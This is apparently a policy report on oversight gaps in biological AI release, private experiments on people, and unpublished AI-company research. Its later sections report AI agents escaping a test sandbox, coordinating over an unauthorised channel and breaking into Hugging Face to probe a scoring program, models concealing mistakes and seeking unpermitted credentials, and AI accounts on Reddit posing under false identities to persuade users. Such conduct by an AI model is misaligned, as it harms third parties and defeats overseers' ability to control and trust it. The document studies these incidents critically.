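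If a release can't be undone, the best time to check a model is after training ends and before its weights are released. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) calls this the embargo window and argues that governments should focus on it. The July policy requires nothing during this window. Screening DNA orders can catch some misuse later, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the government's November 2026 screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of biological models.

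A funding condition could do more for the oversight of biological models than for that of most other AI. Epoch AI finds that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, and American universities depend heavily on federal research money. A federal agency could ask grant-funded teams for a risk assessment before they release certain models. However, companies produce a much larger share of the best-known models, and the condition would miss many of those.

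A team could also avoid the condition fairly easily by finding another funder. For biological models whose developers report how much computing they used in training, Epoch AI's estimates range from roughly one day on a single graphics chip to a run costing several million dollars or more. A foundation or start-up could afford most of that range. An agency would have to keep the review quick enough that scientists did not prefer to look for money elsewhere.

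### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

No rule governs release, so the protection in an open biological model depends on its developers' choices. Evo 2 is the most useful example because its developers took a precaution and other researchers later tested how well it worked.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California funded largely by private donors, developed Evo 2 with Nvidia and university scientists. It is unconfirmed whether any federal grant also supported the work.

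Evo 2 works somewhat like the language models behind chatbots, but with DNA in place of words. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, its developers trained it on about 9 trillion base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA, from every domain of life. By repeatedly predicting the next letter in a sequence, the model learns patterns that evolution has preserved, and scientists can use these to estimate whether a mutation is likely to damage a gene. The largest version has 40 billion parameters.

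The developers left viruses that can infect human cells out of Evo 2's training data because they expected this to make the model worse at predicting or writing those viruses' sequences. They reported that Evo 2 was weaker at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions about them.

This weakness is a deliberate precaution against misuse, but it also hinders useful research. A scientist studying how a human virus evolves, perhaps to improve a vaccine, gets less help from Evo 2 than she would from a model trained on all the available data.

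The Arc Institute made Evo 2 unusually open by releasing the model's weights, code and training data. Other scientists could inspect the training data and adapt the model to their own work. They could also fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on sequences the developers had excluded.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could undo the exclusion. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on viral sequences, holding some back for the test. They measured the model's perplexity, which is lower when a sequence fits the patterns the model has learned. After a small amount of fine-tuning, perplexity on the held-back viral sequences fell to the level of harmless DNA like that in the original training data. The researchers concluded that the data exclusion was not tamper-resistant in this setting.

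The result is strong evidence that someone with suitable skills could cheaply reverse much of the exclusion. It is much weaker evidence that the model could then help someone make a weapon. Low perplexity shows that a model has learned the statistical patterns in a group of sequences, but a virus designed with it might still not work. Only laboratory experiments could show whether it did, and those experiments could be dangerous.

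Epoch AI makes the same point about any model whose developer excludes data from training and then shares the weights. It warns against treating a safeguard as evidence that nobody can use a model for harm. Excluding data probably still helps against a careless or inexperienced user, who would have to notice that data was missing and know how to replace it.

Developers that keep a model on their own computers have more ways to restrict its use. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the web server for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins. Users cannot remove this restriction by fine-tuning, because the server does not give them the model's weights. They also cannot examine or adapt the model as freely as they can Evo 2.

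*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluators testing a model before release should allow for what it could plausibly do after someone adds more biological data. A reviewer of Evo 2 would then have looked at a fine-tuned version as well as the one the developers planned to publish. This would have made the review slower and more expensive, but the later test suggests it would have been worthwhile.

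### A model built for viruses

Some teams cannot leave viruses out of their training data because they study viruses. The Protein Set Transformer (PST) is a model for analysing the great variety of viruses found in environmental and other samples. Its developers trained it on viral genomes and explained in their paper why they considered the biosecurity risk low.

They pointed out that only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans and only 1% infect mammals. Four of the human viruses appear on a US government list of potential bioterrorism agents. The developers did not train the model to account for a virus's host, so they expected these few viruses to have little influence on it. They also noted that the smallest unit PST works with is a whole protein, which should make it a poor tool for choosing individual mutations.

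The argument about whole proteins is the more convincing of the two because it concerns what the model can do. The share of human viruses in the training data is only indirect evidence. Readers would have learned more about the risk from a direct test on those viruses.

Another defence is that a model only analyses sequences and does not write them. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* (2026) uses this argument for two models whose training data included human pathogens, and compares them favourably with Evo. The distinction is reasonable because a user has more work to do if a program can't generate a genome. But prediction can also be dangerous. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that several tools in its highest category of concern have abilities such as predicting mutations that may help pandemic pathogens evade immunity.

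Demand for virus models will persist even though some developers exclude viral data. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* (2026) introduces LucaVirus, a model built specifically for viruses, and says that technical and biosafety problems had limited the use of Evo and similar models in virology. Such research has real benefits, but it also poses a problem for oversight, because one team's decision to exclude data may leave the task to another team with a different view of the risk.

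PST's developers did at least publish their reasoning, so that others could disagree with it. No federal rule required them to do even that.

### How many models have safeguards

Evo 2's developers were unusual in taking any precaution. To measure how common safeguards are, Epoch AI searched academic databases and preprint servers for papers that introduced biological AI models from September 2024 onwards, and found about 34,000 candidates. It used language models to select the relevant papers and extract details such as training data, release method and safeguards. Its researchers reviewed 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry in which the language models had found a safeguard.

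The survey counted only concrete measures as safeguards, such as excluding dangerous sequences, blocking harmful outputs or restricting access. It did not count statements that the benefits outweighed the risks. The survey included frontier large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, because people can use them for biology too.

| Models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey | Share with any documented safeguard |
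|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| The 72 notable models | 35% |
| Frontier large language models | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |

The last row matters most here, and it covers only about 17 models. For about a third of these, developers filtered dangerous sequences out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did. Most of the others had safety techniques applied after training. Formal risk assessments before release were also rare. Developers reported one for 2.5% of all models, and 60% of those were frontier language models.

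The true share with safeguards is probably somewhat higher. Epoch AI checked the safeguards its software found but not whether it had missed any, which would have meant rereading more than a thousand papers. Developers may also have taken precautions that they didn't describe in their papers. Even so, the general picture would change only if the survey had missed a very large number of safeguards.

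An earlier survey, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), similarly found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models in Epoch AI's database. The two surveys selected their models differently, so their figures do not form a trend, but they also give no sign of rapid improvement.

A low percentage isn't necessarily a sign of negligence, because a model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve, for example, may need no biosecurity safeguard. It would be more useful to know how many of the dangerous models are freely available. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to estimate this in their Global Risk Index.

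The project began with 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. The researchers narrowed these to 57 state-of-the-art tools and gave each a combined score for its abilities relevant to misuse, its maturity and its availability. They rated 13 tools (23%) Red, which means they recommend action, and 15 Amber, which means they recommend case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

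According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the Red tools are open source, which means at least eight of the 13. That is more worrying than Epoch AI's 1.4%, although it comes from a far smaller sample. The researchers picked the most advanced tools, so their results don't show that 23% of all biological AI models are dangerous. The scores mainly show which tools need closer testing, and a Red rating does not prove that someone could use a tool to cause a disaster.

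Developers in 24 countries made the 57 tools, so American funding rules could have covered only some of them. Most of the tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, but the July policy requires OSTP to review it at least every four years, so it could fall several generations of models behind.

RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory, a continuously updated successor to the index. It plans to give the public summaries and trusted government users more detailed assessments. It also plans a calculator where developers can enter a model's features and release plans and get a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. The calculator will not certify that a model is safe, and developers will be free to ignore the result. Still, a university without biosecurity specialists could find it more useful than the single paragraph of advice in the 2024 policy.

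Neither survey provides much information about models that companies keep secret, as the start-up does in Project D. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies develop for their own use. This gap may grow because, according to Teran, companies increasingly rely on private biological datasets for their competitive advantage. A model trained on such data could be more capable than any in the surveys, and the July policy would not require the company to tell anyone about it.

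## Experiments on people by private companies

American rules on experiments with people, like those on dangerous biology, depend on who funds the work. A university team using a federal grant to test how a chatbot affects people's moods usually needs a committee's approval first, while a company can usually run the same test on its own customers without outside approval.

The committee is an institutional review board (IRB). It has at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Before a study starts, the board checks that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the likely benefits justify any remaining risks. It also checks that participants will give informed consent, meaning they agree to take part after learning what the study involves. The board can demand changes or refuse approval. It can also waive consent,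 but only if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and some other conditions are met.

### When a study needs review

The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, requires this review for research that participating federal agencies conduct or support. Its scope clause also covers research that an agency regulates, as in the Social Security Administration's version, *To what does this policy apply?*

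An institution can also commit itself to reviewing all its research. The *Statement of Commitment to the Principles Governing Human Subjects Research* commits the University of Maryland Eastern Shore to protecting participants in all the research its board oversees, whoever funds it. Maryland law would require this anyway.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules that do apply to privately funded research. A company that tests a new drug on people to win approval for it needs the participants' consent and an IRB's review. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* explains that the FDA's rules can also cover basic research if it uses a regulated medical device in a way that poses a significant risk to participants. An AI program that diagnoses disease from scans may be such a device, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't.

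Suppose the frontier developer in Project E sells its new model and gives half its customers a version that flatters them more, to see whether they use it for longer. The company takes no federal research money, has not promised to follow the Common Rule and is not developing a medical product. Consumer law still forbids it from deceiving its customers, but no federal rule requires an IRB to review the test beforehand.

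### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment to test whether emotions spread through a social network. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported it in *PNAS*, the journal of the National Academy of Sciences. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University during the study.

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of what their friends have posted. For one week, the company's software left some emotional posts out of the feeds of 689,003 people. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software had a 10% to 90% chance of omitting each post of the relevant kind. Each group had a control group, whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained a word from a standard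 list, so the researchers did not read any posts. They measured how many emotional words the users wrote themselves.

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Change in positive words users wrote | Change in negative words users wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

The largest change amounts to one fewer positive word in every thousand. Its effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.02, or a fiftieth of the standard deviation between users. Kramer and his colleagues argued that small effects add up, and that even their smallest, 0.001, would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. But word counts are an indirect measure of mood, since people may write fewer cheerful words simply because their friends' conversation has changed.

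The typical user probably suffered little or no harm, and most of the controversy was about consent. The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. This argument is weak because general terms don't tell users that a particular experiment is under way or how to decline it.

The Common Rule did not bind Facebook because, as Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* explains, the company received no federal research funding and did not plan to seek approval for a medical product. Cornell's position was less clear because it was subject to federal rules. Its IRB decided it did not need to review the study, on the grounds that Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only the results.

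Cornell's public account of this decision changed slightly. The statement in TagTeam's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* says Hancock had no access "to any data at any time". The version in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014) limits the claim to "individual, identifiable data". The paper credits all three authors with designing the research.

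Cornell may still have applied the rules correctly, since they depend mainly on whether an institution's staff interact with participants or obtain identifiable information about them. But if it did, a professor can help design an experiment that her own IRB might reject, let a company run it and then publish the results. *United in Big Data?*, which collected scholars' opinions on partnerships with companies, warns that academics may face accusations of using these partnerships to avoid regulation. Many of the scholars also complained that they had to follow stricter rules than private firms.

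In July 2014 Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, acknowledged in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, although *PNAS* normally expects its authors to do so. He defended the decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

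A journal can refuse a paper, but by then the experiment is over. Facebook's experiment had ended more than two years before publication. Facebook apologised that October and planned stricter internal review of research on its users, according to UMIACS's *Grimmelmann Featured in Christian Science Monitor Article About Facebook Research*. The change was voluntary, and the company could later reverse it.

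### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users who had not agreed to take part, though the researchers had consulted an ethics committee first. From November 2024 to March 2025 they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who find a reply convincing award it a "delta", so the forum has a public record of people changing their minds.

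*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary of the study, describes three versions of the experiment. The team assigned each post to one of them at random. In the generic version, language models received only the post. In the personalised version, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's history. In the last version, the team used a model fine-tuned on earlier comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, a language model chose the best one, and a semi-automated account posted it.

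The personalised replies received deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the fine-tuned model's 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. Knowing personal details therefore made little or no difference. The team had replied to 1,061 posts but left out those that were later deleted, which reduced the sample to 478. This could have distorted the results, for example if people who were not persuaded deleted their posts more often.

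Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the team falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent. The team says that a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, so whoever checked them either missed the false identities or allowed them.

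According to the university's account, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, the ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum prohibits bots and requires users to disclose AI-generated comments, so the researchers did not follow the advice to comply with the rules.

The team's summary describes the study as approved by the committee, but in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson says that the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force. Zurich's system failed partly because nobody had to follow the committee's good advice. Under the Common Rule, an American IRB could have refused approval, and a covered study could not have gone ahead without it.

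The committee afterwards issued a formal warning to the project leader, but it judged the risks to be minimal and declined to block publication, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers then decided not to publish their results. The summary was already circulating, so anyone can repeat its claim that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people, but other scientists have no full paper or dataset to check it against.

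The committee said it intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before the studies begin. Whether the university has made these changes is unconfirmed. Consulting a forum's members first could reveal objections that a committee of academics would miss. It could also spoil some experiments, since people who know that bots are present may respond differently.

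In research reported in early 2025, OpenAI used the same forum more safely, by using a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView discussions to test how persuasive its models were. The forum's moderators, who had condemned the Zurich study, pointed out that this did not involve experimenting on people without their consent. Whether anyone outside OpenAI reviewed the test is unconfirmed, though even a federally funded university can often use publicly available posts without full IRB review.

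OpenAI's method probably posed much less risk to the forum's members than the study that had gone to an ethics committee. It also gave weaker evidence, because researchers cannot tell from an old discussion whether a new reply would have changed the author's mind.

### Maryland's law

Maryland passed a law in 2002 that requires researchers to follow the federal rules whoever pays for their work. Capital News Service's *Child Research Not Threatened by Court Ruling, Groups Assure Maryland Legislature* (2001) describes two scandals that preceded the law. A participant in one study had died, and another study had exposed nearly 200 children to lead poisoning. In August 2001 Maryland's highest court allowed participants in the lead paint study to sue the researchers for failing to inform them of the risks. Before the law passed, research institutions told legislators that the state did not need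 to intervene.

The statute, as reproduced in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025), prohibits anyone from conducting research using a human subject except in accordance with the federal regulations. This applies even to research that the federal regulations would not otherwise cover. An IRB must also show the final minutes of a meeting to anyone who asks, within 30 days, though it may remove confidential material first.

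The enforcement provisions are much weaker. The attorney general may ask a court to stop unlawful research, but the law sets no specific fine. The state may not duplicate federal enforcement, and it may not sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is unwarranted. In a letter to the federal Office for Human Research Protections, Schwartz (2002), an assistant attorney general, promised to pass on complaints and to defer to the office wherever it asserted jurisdiction. This arrangement makes sense for a hospital with federal grants, but if a company is not subject to the Common Rule, the state would have to investigate on its own.

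The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Henry tested the law in September 2014 by complaining to the attorney general about Facebook and OkCupid, a dating site that had misled some users about how compatible they were with potential dates. CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reports that Grimmelmann had asked both companies for their IRB minutes. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not reply, which he took as an admission that they had no IRBs.

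Maryland's attorney general, Doug Gansler, said his office would review the allegations. Facebook replied that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland law applied to its research. The outcome of the review is unconfirmed, as is whether Maryland has ever enforced the law against a technology company. The state would also have to show that the law covers a California company with users in Maryland.

### Would ordinary product testing become research?

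Critics of the professors' interpretation say it would make normal business illegal. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) argues that companies in many kinds of industries would risk breaking the law through very basic experiments and modifications. The number of such tests also makes reviewing them difficult. *The Upworthy Research Archive* contains 32,487 experiments in which one media company compared headlines and images to see what readers would click on, more than a committee could usefully have examined individually.

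The Common Rule covers only research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A test of two headlines for one article is not normally designed to do that. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* notes that only some of the ways companies learn about people count as human-subjects research.

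The Maryland Attorney General (2002) advised the governor that the state's law extends the federal regulations to privately funded research but keeps their exemptions from review. Researchers need a reasonable process for deciding what is exempt, and federal guidance says that investigators should not decide this themselves. A company could probably approve routine tests by category, which would cost far less than reviewing each one in full.

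The definition is less helpful for experiments more serious than a headline test, because it depends on purpose. The developer in Project E can call its flattery test product development if it runs the test only to keep its customers. The same test looks much more like research if the developer runs it to publish a paper about human psychology, although the customers face the same risk. A company could then reduce its legal risk by keeping its findings secret. The bioethicist Eric Meslin similarly warned after the Facebook study that too much criticism of the company could "drive research underground and make it more secretive".

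Grimmelmann's main reply, in a later article that AcaWiki summarises in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, is that the reasons for such rules do not depend on who pays for the experiment. The rules protect participants' health, safety and dignity, and guard against researchers' self-interest and dishonesty. A company that profits from an experiment may have more self-interest than a professor does.

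This is a strong case for some review of private experiments, but not for sending every product change to a board designed for universities. A better rule might require review when a company deceives its users or deliberately tries to alter their moods or beliefs, whether or not it intends to publish. That rule would cover the Facebook and OkCupid experiments but exempt most headline tests. Legislators would still have to distinguish such experiments from advertising, which also tries to change people's minds.

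## Research inside AI companies that is never published

Scholars could criticise the emotional contagion study because Facebook and its co-authors published it. If Facebook had kept the results to itself, *PNAS*'s editors would have had no paper to question, and most of the 689,003 users in the experiment would probably never have heard of it.

Much of the work in Project E is invisible in this way. A journal applies its rules when a scientist submits a paper, and many product rules apply only when a company starts selling something. The frontier developer in Project E has finished a model that its employees use every day, but it has not submitted a paper or started selling the model.

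An unpublished result escapes the checks that normally accompany publication or release:

- Journal editors and conference reviewers do not look for errors or ask whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the work.
- Other research groups do not try to replicate it, so a mistake or a lucky result can survive for years.
- Independent testers cannot examine a model that they cannot use.
- Journalists, other scientists and the people whom the work affects cannot criticise it.

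A company may have good checks of its own, and some hire outsiders to test their models before release. Even then, only the research team, its managers and the hired testers know the result. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that many employees and contracted testers of AI companies have signed non-disclosure agreements. Government officials know only what the company chooses to tell them or what the law requires it to report.

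### What stays inside

A developer can keep four things to itself, and outsiders lose something different with each.

| What stays inside | Example from Project E | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | How the company trained the model | The chance to repeat the work, find its flaws and build on it |
| Capability findings | How much the model could help someone with a biological or computer attack | Time to prepare before other people have a similar model |
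| Safety findings | Tests in which the model hid a mistake or ignored a restriction | A warning about faults that other companies' models may share |
| A model in internal deployment | The model that employees use to write code and run experiments | Knowledge of what the model is doing, and any chance to test it |

Secrecy about methods mainly slows science and competition, though it sometimes keeps a dangerous technique from people who would misuse it. Secrecy about safety findings is harder to defend, because another developer may repeat a failure it could have avoided.

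### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best general measure of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that can be adapted to many uses, such as the one behind a chatbot. The researchers score each company out of 100 on what it discloses, such as how much computing power it used in training and whether outsiders evaluated the model's risks. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it.

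| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents that the researchers collected |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Reports from seven companies, and the researchers' own searches for six |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the 2024 progress in transparency has been reversed. The averages alone are weak evidence for this. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025, as Stanford HAI also notes when comparing the scores, and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. The 2024 average rose partly because companies disclosed previously secret information in their reports, whereas six companies in the 2025 edition submitted no report.

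Mistral's score fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, but Google's fell by only six, Anthropic's by five and Amazon's by two. Mistral was one of the six companies without a report, which may explain part of its fall. Some companies clearly stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Disclosure has probably declined, but at most of these companies by less than the 18-point fall in the average suggests.

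Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They published many evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already been trained on the answer.

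The index covers companies' flagship models, so it is a poor guide to research that never leads to a product. A company could score 95, as IBM did, and still have unreleased models that nobody outside it knows about.

### Limits on publication at Google DeepMind

In spring 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes a six-month embargo on papers the company considers strategic. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers also blocked some papers altogether, including ones that compared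 Google's Gemini models unfavourably with competitors'.

An embargo on a training method temporarily protects a commercial lead, but other scientists eventually get the method. Blocking unfavourable comparisons damages the scientific record more, because readers see mostly the comparisons that favour Gemini.

One DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that they could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. In that 2017 paper, Google scientists described the design that OpenAI later used for its GPT models. Google's managers could fairly cite it as a reason for the new rules, since publishing it helped a rival. It is also the clearest example of what science could lose, because researchers all over the world built on it.

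According to a summary on Berkowitz's blog, DeepMind says the process prevents wasted effort by telling researchers early on which work they can publish. The company also says it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both points may be true, but they don't answer the main criticism, because the papers a company holds back are likely to be the ones its rivals most want to read, and the number of published papers doesn't measure what was withheld. The scientists' claims are also weakly supported, since they come from anonymous sources in a single newspaper report and the press accounts give no count of blocked papers.

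### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

A company can also publish results but withhold the model that produced them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems during an evaluation and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

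OpenAI had been announcing results from unreleased models for months. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions to ten old problems and mentions that in May the company had shared a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

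In September OpenAI said its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but didn't name them. For the next few weeks, a doctoral student working on one of those problems could not find out whether the company already had a proof.

The October release was much more open. OpenAI said how many problems it had tried, estimated the computing costs and published summaries of some of the model's reasoning. It did not publish the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

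Mathematics is the field best suited to publishing results without the model, because a reader can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it. OpenAI supplied versions of some of the results in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, so a computer can do much of the checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. A Lean proof confirms that the logic holds, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the result is new or important.

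The benefit of publication was visible within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. The same error might have lasted much longer inside the company. But many other findings could not be checked just by reading them. If OpenAI announced that a secret model could not help a novice make a dangerous virus, outsiders would need access to the model, or at least to the full record of the tests, to verify the claim.

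Mathematicians were divided over how far to cooperate. OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians and begins by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. The panel fears a two-tier system in which the companies leave the rest of the field behind. It also cites the custom that mathematicians who publish a paper understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A person who types a prompt may be unable to do any of these things.

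The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) took a harder line, calling the release "a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies (The Indian Express, *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*), so they are probably not typical of the profession.

The association's complaint about volume is harder to dismiss. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet et al., 2026) is otherwise enthusiastic about AI in science, but it argues that peer review cannot cope with plausible manuscripts produced at this scale. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on AI-generated results, which may help. Meanwhile, checking the manuscripts falls largely to people who did not ask for them and can't question the model that wrote them.

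Other companies are doing similar research. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions advances from Anthropic and Google, and an unreleased research version of a model was involved there too.

### Late safety findings and models at work inside the company

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. The public was therefore using the model while the test results remained inside the company.

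Google published a six-page model card three weeks after releasing the model. At an international summit the year before, it had promised to report its models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly, and British lawmakers later accused it of a breach of trust (Fortune, 2025). Google had called the first public version a "preview". If a duty to report begins at release, companies have a reason to dispute what counts as a release.

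Some safety findings become public only because a company volunteers them. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, the incidents included models concealing mistakes, seeking credentials they had no permission to use, and uploading files to the public internet. OpenAI also published a framework for reporting such incidents in future, which it described as voluntary because the industry has no common standard for disclosure. Outsiders can't tell whether six is the full number, or whether other companies have had more.

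What outsiders know about internal deployment also depends on what companies volunteer. Anthropic announced in the same week that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost none in February. The company counts Claude as leading when it takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result, while a person mainly reviews and approves the work. About 30,000 AI agents work inside Anthropic at any one time. The company uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, for safety monitoring.

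It is unclear how much of this work uses models that customers can't yet buy. Either way, an outsider who tests only Anthropic's public products will learn little about what the agents do inside the company, where they may have access to confidential code and the next model. Anthropic warned that models that speed up their own development could become harder for people to understand or control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

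A model can also harm people outside the company before it is released. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world.

Hugging Face discovered the attack and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents, which it was running in a test, had probably been responsible, and it then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

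OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports the same day, so the public could compare OpenAI's account with two others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

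METR also concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This finding is also useful to developers other than OpenAI, because they too use automatic scoring and can look for the same behaviour in their own tests.

No journal would have reviewed this test beforehand, and a rule that takes effect when a company releases a product would not have covered it. The outside investigations came more than a month after the break-in. Investigators of such an incident also need the agents' messages and records, which the developer normally holds.

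### Do the reasons for secrecy apply to a government evaluator?

Companies say they keep research secret mainly to protect trade secrets, prevent theft of models and data, and prevent misuse. Each of these reasons can justify withholding research from the public, but they are less convincing as reasons to withhold it from a government evaluator, an official body that tests models or checks a developer's own tests.

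A trade secret loses its value when a competitor learns it, so a company has good reason not to publish its training methods. A government evaluator is not a competitor, but it could leak what it receives. O'Brien and colleagues found that AI companies worry about such leaks because security outside their own buildings may be poor. The best response is to limit what the evaluator collects. An official who needs to know whether a model can find weaknesses in power-station software doesn't need to know how the company trained it. Confidentiality rules can also protect what officials receive, as they can for universities' reports under the July policy.

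Security is a stronger objection when an evaluator asks for the model itself. Each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and a government computer holding several companies' models would be an especially attractive one. But this objection is mainly about where testing takes place, since officials could test the model on the company's own computers and take away only the results. According to Scripps News, Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators see about as much of its internal systems as its own risk staff do, which suggests that at least one developer considers the difficulties manageable. However, a company may trust an evaluator it has chosen more than one that a government sends.

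Preventing misuse is a reason for companies to inform the government privately and early. If a new model could help criminals attack hospitals' computers, publishing the details might prompt them to try, but the people who defend those computers need as much warning as possible.

A serious remaining worry is that the government might want to use a dangerous capability itself. An agency that learns of a new way to break into computers could tell the military instead of the people who could fix the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government could credibly signal that it does not intend to turn a capability into a weapon. Such a promise would be hard to verify, and a company that doubted it would have a better reason to be cautious about sharing its findings than fear of bad publicity.

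### The reporting gap

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society about how information on dangerous AI capabilities reaches the people who could act on it. They identified what they call a reporting gap, in which people who discover such a capability have several reasons not to tell the government.

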